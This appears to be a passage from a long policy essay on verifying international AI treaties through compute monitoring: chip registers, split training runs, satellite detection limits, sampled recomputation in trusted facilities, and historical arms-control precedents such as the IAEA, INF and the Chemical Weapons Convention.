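| Does a fixed quantity keep its significance? | No | Nearly | Mostly | Mostly |

### Counts, traces and copies

Inspectors who monitor plutonium measure the material that the rules restrict, although it is difficult to measure exactly because large plants handle it as liquid and powder. In a plant that processes eight tonnes a year, a measurement error of 1 percent comes to 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. A register of 10,000 chips would verify a limit on chips, but it would provide very little evidence of compliance with a ban on training a certain kind of model, because that ban concerns how the chips are used.

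*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an Uppsala University article by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari that draws on data from 33 arms treaties, illustrates the difference with sarin. This nerve agent has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it has found a violation. A cluster of AI chips can train medical models or cyberweapons, so an inspector who finds one still has to judge whether it is being used for something dangerous. This contrast is slightly overstated, since the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers ingredients such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. But a chemical plant is still easier to inspect, because it needs the right equipment for each product and an inspector can test a sample from the pipes.

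Physical weapons programmes also leave traces that are hard to remove. Iran renovated a workshop at the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran before letting the IAEA take samples there in 2003, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. In 1992 investigators collected soil from Birjinni, a Kurdish village that Iraqi aircraft had bombed four years earlier, and a British laboratory found breakdown products of sarin in it.

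A chip looks the same after a training run as it did before. The remaining evidence consists of logs and copies of the model saved during training, which the operator can keep, alter or delete. Inspectors can rerun part of a declared job to check it, but only if the operator has kept the files and hands them over.

The people who work on AI models may be a more durable source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, counts the contributors named in papers on prominent models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Many people could reveal a secret project of that size, although Baker and colleagues expect the numbers to fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

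A training run produces a file. The parameters of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), and would fit on a portable drive. Under the INF treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles and could be sure those missiles were gone. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that no comparable check exists for a model, because a state that has deleted every copy cannot prove it.

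Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training may run on only a few. Barnett therefore thinks a regime has to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, since containing them afterwards would mean watching very small clusters as well.

Timing matters a great deal in monitoring computing. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month, a goal based on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. An operator can switch chips within minutes from answering customers' queries to training a model, without changing anything an inspector counted the day before.

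### One training run at ten sites

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 operations. This is the level above which a California law, SB 53, regulates developers, and a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues. An H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that each one manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations:

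10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

The developer could use roughly 29,000 chips for 100 days, a small part of a leading company's capacity. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 equalled 1.7 million H100s. The run would occupy less than 2 percent of that capacity for 100 days, or all of it for under two days.

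A single site with 29,000 chips would draw around 30 megawatts, and satellites would probably find it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the practical lower limit for satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. Data centres above that size usually need large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd beside a fairly small building. At a site with 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket.

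If the run were divided among ten sites with 2,900 chips each, each site would draw about 3 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. It found all those above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence, and an intelligence agency may do better, but a verifier would be unwise to rely on satellite images to find sites this small.

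Inspectors admitted to one of the ten sites could count the chips, check the serial numbers, and calculate the most computing the site could have done by itself. In 100 days, its 2,900 chips would perform about 10^25 useful operations, and at most 2.5 × 10^25 at full theoretical speed. The inspectors could therefore rule out that this site had completed the whole run alone in that time.

Inspectors at one data center could not rule out that it had done a tenth of a training run split across ten sites. Power meters would show that the chips were busy. If the inspectors could also read the code, they might see the machines exchanging updates with computers elsewhere, but they would still not know how many other sites were taking part or how much computing the whole run used. To measure the total, they would need access to all ten sites, and if those were in ten countries, ten governments would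 have to agree. Even if inspectors found nothing wrong at all ten, they could not rule out an eleventh.

This example ignores the extra computing needed to split a run. In ordinary training, chips exchange corrections at every step over very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while and then combine the copies, which greatly reduces traffic between sites but makes learning less efficient. A developer would therefore need more than 29,000 chips in all.

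It is uncertain how large distributed training runs can get. The largest published one used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 200 times fewer than the run in the example, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Rahman's simulations suggest that developers could do much larger runs, exceeding every legal threshold proposed so far. But the simulations are based on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies, so the results for very large runs are extrapolations.

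*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares dividing a run among several cloud companies to splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Dividing a run is often more innocent than this comparison suggests. Rahman also cites an analysis of linking 23 large data centres to get around shortages of grid power, so an inspector who finds a link between two sites has not necessarily found a violation.

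### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks: checking the uses of compute that a state or company has declared, and making sure that there are no large undeclared uses.

| Task | Check | Need for the host's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses | The reported work took place as described | High: requires records, code and data |
| Declared uses | The work complied with the rules | High: requires tests of the model, its data or its code |
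| Undeclared uses | Known clusters did no other large jobs | High: requires sensors, records or people on site |
| Undeclared uses | No large clusters are hidden | Lower: satellites and spies help, but chip tracking and searches need access |

A monitoring system is roughly as good as its weakest check, because a state that cheats will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to catch. It could report everything else honestly and lie about one job or keep an undeclared cluster.

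Most monitoring of computing depends on the host state. The host has to make declarations, and a verifier needs inside access to check them, even with techniques meant to keep the details confidential. But a rival can look for hidden clusters without the host's permission.

The third check resembles an audit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls it compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors verify as many entries as they can. The data centre then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

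A small percentage of a very large fleet's work is still a lot of computing. Suppose inspectors account for 99 percent of the work done over 100 days by a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025. At the rate used above, the remaining 1 percent could contain 5.9 × 10^25 operations, 59 times the draft treaty's limit. Baker and colleagues expect sensors outside the chips to leave significant margins of error, so they think these sensors would best suit the early years of an agreement.

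To show that no forbidden run took place, the host has to account for nearly all of its computing, whereas a single authentic log could prove that one did. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this asymmetry among the main challenges of AI verification.

Scher and Thiergart propose a way to make monitoring computing more like monitoring physical goods. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips, for instance by giving 128 chips fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The group could still answer users in text, which requires little data, but would struggle to join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cabling without reading any code. Progress in low-communication training has probably made this limit less effective since 2024. The limit also would not affect hidden sites, whose owners could install any connections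 they liked.

### A threshold that loses its meaning

The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US government has since stated that 4 kilograms could be enough for a weapon. The significance of a kilogram of plutonium has therefore changed slowly over the decades. The significance of a missile changed more, because both sides put more warheads on each one after SALT I froze the number of launchers in 1972.

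The number of operations needed to build a model of a given ability falls much faster than that. Scher and colleagues used an estimate of a threefold reduction each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* supports about sixtyfold, based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing.

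The table applies these rates to the example. It shows how many H100s a developer would need, over 100 days, to match a model that requires 10^26 operations today. The lowest rate, 1.5, is Rahman's assumption for a world in which a treaty restricts AI research.

| Yearly reduction | Now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 29,000 | 19,000 | 13,000 | 8,600 |
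| 3× | 29,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 | 1,100 |
| 10× | 29,000 | 2,900 | 290 | 29 |
| 60× | 29,000 | 480 | 8 | Fewer than 1 |

Under Epoch AI's central estimate, any one of the ten sites could do the whole job after a year. After three years, the job would need 29 chips, not many more than the draft treaty's registration threshold of 16.

The bottom row is hard to believe over three years, and the evidence for all the rates is weak. Companies rarely publish how much computing they used, and developers can tune a model to do well on the tests that researchers use to measure ability. Epoch AI thinks much of the improvement comes from better training data, including material produced by larger models. If a treaty stopped anyone from training larger models, that source of improvement would presumably shrink. Prices are consistent with the estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost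 of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year, though cheaper hardware and competition between sellers also contributed to that fall.

Even the slower rates would change what a host had agreed to. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Most of these do ordinary work, but inspectors would have to confirm that. A host that had opened its few largest sites might soon be asked to open dozens of small ones, or find that the original inspections no longer proved much. By comparison, Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the 1997 inspection procedures under the Chemical Weapons Convention still largely apply.

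Baker and colleagues don't expect any agreement to indefinitely prevent the spread of a given level of AI ability. They see verification mainly as a way to monitor the most advanced systems and give governments time to prepare defences before others can build equivalent ones. Restrictions on chip production and research could extend that time, but would place a heavier burden on the host country.

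### Where compute is easier to monitor

Biological weapons share some of the properties that make computing hard to monitor. A laboratory can grow a large stock of a microbe from one vial, and the same fermenters can produce vaccines. After joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme. Western governments began to grasp its scale only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

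A model can also be multiplied from a single copy, but it cannot run without chips, and AI chips are much harder to make than fermenters. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC and ASML dominate their markets and that only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory these chips need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. If they did this well, they would mainly need to search for hidden chips at the start of an agreement, because new ones could no longer go missing.

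Developers of the most advanced models also need more and more chips. The computing needed to train these models has roughly doubled every six months for the past decade, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

Outsiders can already trace the owners of many AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public information, linked 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could identify the owners of all but roughly a million, which, if all were H100s, would be enough for about 34 of the 10^26 runs at once. Epoch AI's tracing is impressive for a group without inspectors or subpoenas, but it is still far from what a treaty would require. Epoch AI also knows less about where the chips are; its survey of large data centres located only about 15 percent of them.

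Tracking chips also partly addresses the problem of split runs. A developer who splits a run across sites loses efficiency and needs more chips, which makes a good chip register harder to evade. Rahman considers chip tracking one of the most effective countermeasures, along with whistleblowers, and thinks monitoring internet traffic would achieve little.

Some critics doubt that governments can control computing at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would require controlling distributed computing in general. This may become true if ordinary computers can together train the most capable models. Published results are still far from that, and specialised chips retain a large advantage. But the same paper warns that developers could come to depend less on large, visible sites within a decade,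 and the efficiency estimates give some reason to expect this sooner.

### What the host would have to accept

A government will almost certainly know about a plutonium plant on its territory, but it may not know what is running in a data centre there. Even the detailed ownership records described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* identify only the company that owns the chips, which may not be the one using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller firms and then rents it out again. In the Malaysian example, the government would need to trace such a chain of rentals to a customer in China before it could make an accurate declaration.

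The host might also take the blame for violations it failed to detect. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, because they should notice them before an international verifier does. Failure to report could then count as a sign of complicity. This would help establish whether a company had acted alone or with its government's support, which is hard to determine. The requirement would also give a state with few technical staff a good reason to refuse data centres or the agreement.

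Some host states would find it harder than others to compel private owners to admit inspectors. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The United States could pass laws to compel them. A smaller host would have to compel a foreign company that might be able to make its next investment elsewhere. Inspections of private chemical plants offer a precedent, but a chemical company mostly has its own secrets to protect, while a cloud company also has its customers' secrets to protect.

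These companies could also reasonably worry that an inspector who had read their code would soon take a better-paid job with a competitor. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Some military data centres may contain AI chips. Barnett points out that a state could track its civilian chips honestly and still fail to reassure a rival that had no access to its military sites. Excluding these sites would make a monitoring agreement easier for states to accept, but it would also make cheating much easier.

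Monitoring computing also differs in how much time inspectors would spend watching. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or two to three per facility on average, though cameras and seals cover some of the time in between. Because chips can change tasks so quickly, Andersson Sundén and colleagues want continuous monitoring to be the main method for AI, using data on power, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, with visits to investigate anomalies. Continuous observation has precedents, including the American inspectors who spent thirteen years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. However, they watched what left the factory, and the equivalent for a data centre would be a record of what goes on inside.

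Under the same proposal, unusual readings would automatically trigger an inspection. No state would have to make an accusation, which matters because states have been reluctant to demand challenge inspections of countries with powerful allies. A host would therefore lose a form of diplomatic protection that has often been valuable.

Monitoring declared work at willing companies could start with little new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working inside laboratories and data centres, with access to computing records and staff, could already make a secret training run very difficult. This is plausible for companies with many employees and good records. But the host state would have to let foreign officials work beside its engineers every day, and those officials would still see only the sites it had declared.

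## Whether data centres can be inspected without exposing other secrets

Inspecting a data centre is risky for the host mainly because it could expose other work done there. The same chips might train a chatbot one week and sort intercepted messages for an intelligence agency the next, and an inspector who can examine one job may be able to examine the other. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states have accepted this kind of risk with some technologies and refused it with others.

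### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by physical features, production methods, patterns of deployment and how quickly the technology can be converted from one use to the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has large guns and heavy armour. Many drones are harder to tell apart because military and civilian models can look the same. When distinguishability is low, states need more monitoring to catch a violation.

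Integration is how widely a state's armed forces and civilian economy use a technology. It tends to rise when the technology can do many jobs and each extra unit is cheap. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately because they can differ. Armies kept chemical weapons in specialised units, for example, while the chemical industry supplies much of the economy. High integration makes each visit riskier for the host, since inspectors are likely to see equipment, sites and production lines that the agreement does not cover. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, low distinguishability raises the detection level a deal needs, and high integration raises the leakage from each inspection.

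Vaynman and Volpe apply the two measures to 24 weapons technologies. Some technologies changed category over time, which makes 29 episodes.

| Type of technology | Episodes | Examples | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, few uses | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, satellites before 1970 | Limits, at first without inspectors |
| Distinguishable, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Limits in many cases, with no inspections or restricted ones |
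| Indistinguishable, few uses | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology, early rockets | Limits in three cases, some with intrusive inspections |
| Indistinguishable, many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology after 1953, satellites after 1970 | Only the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors |

These counts are weak evidence on their own. In the two indistinguishable groups, states reached agreements in three of six episodes where the technology had few uses and in one of five where it had many. If the four agreements were spread at random across the eleven episodes, a gap at least that large would appear about 35 percent of the time. Vaynman and Volpe also did the classifying themselves. More persuasive evidence comes from technologies that changed category while the rival states stayed the same.

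In 1962 American intelligence knew where the Soviet Union launched its space rockets, but the space programme shared boosters and launch sites with the missile force. The American proposal of 1964 to freeze missile numbers therefore called for inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By 1971 the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. American analysts could now tell them apart, and the SALT I negotiators stopped asking for inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the changes in the rockets and say that better satellites had little to do with it. In earlier work with Coe, Vaynman had credited the satellites. The rockets changed and the satellites improved in the same few years, so this case can't show which mattered more.

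By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of American-Soviet talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and American officials struggled to find a way to prove it wasn't a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian systems. Yet the two governments signed SALT II in 1979 and the INF treaty in 1987, so bad relations alone don't explain the failures.

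An American official wrote in 1967 that outsiders could often find a nuclear facility but usually could not tell what went on inside without inspecting it. Data centres are similar in this respect. States accepted nuclear inspections partly because inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft by visiting a power reactor. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they raised no wider military objection and saw some advantage in letting the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

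### The "dead zone" argument

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control. AI was not one of their 24 technologies, because their rules excluded anything that only supports or improves other weapons. Its place in the dead zone is therefore a prediction. They develop it in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND. The argument runs as follows:

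1. Military and civilian AI look alike, and a state can quickly convert one to the other.
2. Checking a limit on military AI therefore requires deep access, probably including algorithms, training data and plans for using the system.
3. AI is becoming part of most military and economic activity, so deep access would expose secrets that have nothing to do with the limit.
4. States will refuse that access, even when both sides would gain from restraint.

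Vaynman and Volpe conclude that proposals for an AI version of the IAEA are "fundamentally flawed" when applied to the large general-purpose models that most AI products are built on. They cite a November 2024 announcement by Anthropic as a sign that AI companies publicise their advances. Anthropic said its Claude model was running in a Top Secret environment, where the US nuclear weapons agency was helping to evaluate its risks. The announcement also shows how soon a commercial model can enter classified work.

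### An agreement to keep military AI distinct

Missiles and space launchers became distinct because of choices governments made, which suggests that governments could also separate military AI from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and AI companies form a "cartel" to keep the two distinct. Members might put a verifiable digital mark in every military system, run such systems on special chips or isolated networks, and require them to produce reasoning that people can follow. The cartel would audit members' military systems and withhold advanced military AI from states that rejected its standards.

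Leading states would gain because rivals could see their military AI and be deterred by it, and because limits on particular weapons would still be possible. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join because they want access to government buyers and fear being shut out of markets.

A government that wanted to hide a military model could leave out the mark and run the model on civilian chips, so other members would still need to look for unmarked military work in civilian data centres. The audits would also take outsiders into military AI programmes, which are among the places a state would least want them. Vaynman and Volpe accept that members would be tempted to cheat. In a footnote, they limit the idea to a world in which the first state to build human-level AI can't use it to eliminate its rivals, blurring military and civilian systems brings no large or lasting advantage, and the rules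 don't expose damaging corporate information. The last condition assumes that much of the problem that put AI in the dead zone has already been solved.

Their 2023 article suggests restricting what states do with AI instead of restricting the technology itself. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes an agreement of this kind from 2024, when the United States and China affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. States can observe some harmful actions without entering a data centre, but only after the damage is done. The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 are more modest, and the same article treats them as voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding.

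### The argument that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, give reasons for refusal that would apply even if inspections exposed no secrets. They argue that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They also think that China, because it is behind in advanced models and chips, wants rules that slow the United States while China catches up. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, software and cloud access.

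Dodge and Hochberg regard verification as nearly impossible because the same model can draft a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design on the same day without any change an inspector could count. According to a closing note, Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, from ideas developed in a conversation with one of the authors.

Monitoring would be uneven because some countries are more open than others. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblowers and staff interviews as the methods that states could introduce soonest, but a government can defeat them by giving secret work to a small, closely watched group. That is probably easier in China than in California, so an agreement that relied heavily on these methods would tend to catch American violations more often than Chinese ones.

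The historical evidence is less convincing. Dodge and Hochberg cite German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles, but by their own account the other parties knew about the violations and did nothing. Better inspection would not have fixed that failure of enforcement. Dodge and Hochberg also want controls on cloud access and on chips already sold, which depend on knowing who has chips and who rents them. Yet they describe present enforcement as leaky and say that computing power can't be inspected or capped. If governments learned to trace chips well enough to make those controls work, they would also have solved part of the verification problem.

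Dodge and Hochberg's view of Chinese motives is hard to test, because they treat a Chinese proposal for AI rules as a sign of bad faith. Whether China would cheat depends partly on its chance of being caught. If that chance were low, they would have a strong case even against a treaty with fair terms.

### Limits that ignore a model's purpose

Nuclear inspectors don't have to read a government's intentions, since they can account for material that would be needed for a bomb whatever the government wants. A limit on the size of training runs would work in a similar way. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments:

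6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

An inspector enforcing a size limit mainly needs those two numbers and a way to confirm them. Compliance would not depend on what the text said or whether the model would later serve a bank or an air force. If a rule only required developers to declare large runs in advance, they would have to disclose even less about the content of those runs.

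Verifying a limit on military models would require much more access. Baker and colleagues suggest that such a rule might restrict the use of weapons data in training, so someone would have to examine the training data. They add that small models may be enough for many narrow military tasks, so some of this work would be too small for their methods to monitor.

So the dead-zone argument is strong for limits on military AI and weaker for limits on computation. *Verification for International AI Governance* makes a similar distinction. It rates rules on data-centre computation as not verifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, while the prospects for regulating AI-enabled weapons improve only from "very limited" to "limited". However, a limit on computation is a crude substitute for a limit on weapons, and inspectors still have to confirm that the declared numbers match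 what the chips did.

### Separating sensitive work

States can partly choose how closely their AI computing is integrated with other military systems. Armed forces may use AI almost everywhere, but they don't have to run it on the chips that inspectors visit. *Verification for International AI Governance* advises governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that later inspections reveal less. It also suggests research into data centres built in containers, which inspectors could check before an army moved them to secret locations.

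Separating military from commercial computing would cost money, because a state could no longer shift spare capacity between the two. It also works only if the secret sites are monitored in some way, since a state could otherwise do forbidden work there. The chemical weapons treaty is a partial precedent. Vaynman and Volpe note that its negotiators had to protect the trade secrets of a very large civilian industry, and that states still accepted inspections. But chemical weapons had a narrow military role, while AI is likely to be common in both civilian and military life. The treaty therefore shows that inspections can be reconciled with protecting trade secrets, but it is weaker evidence that they can be reconciled with protecting military secrets.

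### How a check could return only a yes or no

An inspector standing beside a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. Those tools could in principle be designed to reveal very little to the inspector as well. *Verification for International AI Governance* and Baker and colleagues describe several versions. Combined and simplified, a check on a training run would go like this:

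1. The host and the verifying state inspect the chips and network equipment, agree on the test software, and keep the hardware under watch.
2. As the chips work, trusted hardware produces short strings called cryptographic commitments, which act as sealed records of the data. Any change to the data would produce a different string, but nobody can work back from a string to the data. The verifying state gets the strings and the host keeps the data.
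3. The host declares what the chips did.
4. The verifying state picks segments of the declared run at random. The host can't rewrite the record at this stage, because the strings have already fixed it.
5. The host sends the code, data and saved copies of the model for those segments to a separate computing facility that both sides trust. Computers there confirm that the files match the strings.
6. The facility recomputes the segments and checks whether it gets nearly the same results. Small differences are normal, because chips may round numbers in a different order.
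7. The facility tests whether the run obeyed the rules and releases a pass or a fail. The host controls what information leaves the building, while the verifying state secures the machines inside.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable. Take the earlier example of a run with 10^26 operations, using 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and suppose the host falsified 1 percent of the record. The missing computation would come to 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's upper limit. If every false segment failed when recomputed, 300 random samples would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one:

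1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

If the run were divided into 10,000 segments, 300 samples would amount to 3 percent of the work, or about 870 H100s running for 100 days. Dividing it into 100,000 segments would reduce this to 87 chips, but the host would then need to save the model 100,000 times, filling a one-terabyte drive with each copy.

The assumption that every false segment fails is optimistic. Baker and colleagues warn that a host might fabricate results that pass a simple recomputation, so the facility would need further tests. Recomputation also cannot detect work the host never declared, so power meters or other sensors would have to show that the chips had no time left for it.

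The test results would contain far too little data to reveal a whole model. Each pass or fail is one bit, so 300 results make 300 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains about 8 trillion. Deciding whether to show the host the tests in advance is harder, because a host that knows them can prepare a model to pass, while a host that doesn't can't be sure what they are meant to find. Even with secret tests, the one-bit answer limits how much each could extract.

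### What existed by late 2026

Some methods for inspecting data centres without exposing other secrets have already worked on a small scale. Some chips offer confidential computing, which processes data in a protected area and signs a statement of which program ran. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips can use it to support claims about less sensitive computations at a limited scale. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used the technique in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing the confidential material. However, these partners were cooperating, and inspections under a treaty would have to work even if a government tried to deceive the others.

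| Part of the scheme | Built or demonstrated | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Protected computing on chips | Available on some Nvidia chips; used in a British pilot | Confidence that it can resist a state |
| Signed records of how a model was made | A limited open-source version | Assurance that the records are complete |
| Devices that record network traffic | Established networking technology | Mutually vetted versions for AI clusters |
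| Power and other sensors | Basic measuring technology | Reliable estimates of what each job should use |
| Recomputation of samples | Research methods | Robust tests for fabricated results |
| Facility trusted by rival states | None known | A secure design, a site and an agreement to build it |

Baker and colleagues give reasons to doubt the chips' security. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Manufacturers often can't repair hardware flaws after production. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and the world now has several times that many advanced AI chips.

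Separate devices attached to existing chips would avoid some of these problems, since engineers could make them simple and open to scrutiny by both sides. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that a focused effort might design, build and install them in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, expecting that precise monitoring would require millions of devices and that the most thorough network recorders would need changes to proprietary hardware. In mid-2025 they judged that hosts could probably get round both the chip-based and add-on methods unless substantial further research was done.

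AI has since become much better at finding security flaws. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. A host or a rival could use such a model to attack monitoring equipment, but engineers could also use it to fix flaws in the equipment before installation. Simple devices with published designs would probably benefit most, because both sides could search them for flaws.

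The field is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met on 17 May to discuss recomputation, sensors, confidential computing and mathematical proofs. Naci Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes another workshop, specifically on verifying AI treaties, that about 40 people attended. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on nuclear history to argue for doing the technical work before a political opening appears, and proposes an exchange among verification experts. Panda also warns against planning for the worst case. That seems sensible when several checks overlap and no single device has to be perfect, but less so for a facility that holds a rival's most valuable models.

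### What a narrow answer can reveal

Even a perfectly sealed facility would leave other information outside. Suppose the host declares the start of a large run and the facility later returns a pass. The verifying state also has a chip register listing 29,000 H100s at the site, and its satellites see the building cool down after 100 days. Assuming 4 × 10^14 useful operations per chip each second, its analysts can multiply:

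29,000 × 100 × 86,400 × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 10^26 operations

Their estimate of the run's size might be wrong by a factor of two, since they don't know how efficiently the chips worked. It is still a fair estimate, even though the facility said only that it followed the rules. After several such runs, they could also estimate how often the laboratory trains a new model and whether that pace is increasing.

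In War on the Rocks, Daley calls for "filterability" in monitoring because future AI may extract more information from stored records. Filterable monitoring would separate proof of compliance from everything else and let the host verify what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. Daley considers it unproven that monitoring of advanced computing could do this against a hostile state.

The host could help protect its secrets by keeping the raw data, as in the scheme above, and releasing results in batches or after a delay, but delayed results give less warning. The parties could also agree to delete old reports, though nobody can prove that a government has destroyed every copy. Rules about the facility's output also wouldn't stop the other side from taking satellite pictures.

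This weakens the claim that technology can remove the trade-off between transparency and security, but it doesn't restore the full dead-zone argument. The size and timing of a training run are much less valuable than the model itself, and rivals already learn some of this from satellites, company announcements and leaks. A government might reasonably accept that loss of secrecy in return for confidence that its rival was not secretly training a model. It would have more reason to refuse if the pattern of its computing revealed when it was preparing for war.

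### Physical access in place of new technology

Governments that wanted an agreement soon would not have to wait for all this equipment. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, including physical access to data centres, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors who could read the code and watch engineers set up jobs would still need technical tools, but simpler ones would be enough.

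Human inspectors expose more of a host's secrets than checks run inside a sealed facility. A sealed facility can confirm that a training run was legal without revealing the company's training method, whereas an engineer who reads the code will remember at least some of it. Inspectors also notice things they were not sent to check, such as the names of military customers or a shortage of working chips. If an agreement is made before the equipment for sealed checks is ready, hosts would therefore have to accept the most intrusive inspections in its first years, when the parties would probably trust each other least.

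IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* ("No will, no control"), published in April 2026, argues that lack of political will is a greater obstacle than technology. Under New START, the nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia opened only part of their arsenals to inspection, and only after decades of negotiation. The article suggests that countries could likewise submit only the AI models and data most likely to pose security risks. A host could then keep the rest secret, but if it chose the models itself, a rival would want assurance that it had not held back the most dangerous one. Providing that assurance would again require a search for undeclared work.

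## Terms that have made inspections acceptable

Governments that admit foreign inspectors usually bargain first over who the inspectors will be, what they may see and what they may take away. West Germany and Japan bargained over these terms for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons without compulsory inspection, but every other member had to open its civilian nuclear industry to the IAEA. West German and Japanese firms would therefore have inspectors in their plants while their American competitors did not.

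### Strategic points in nuclear safeguards

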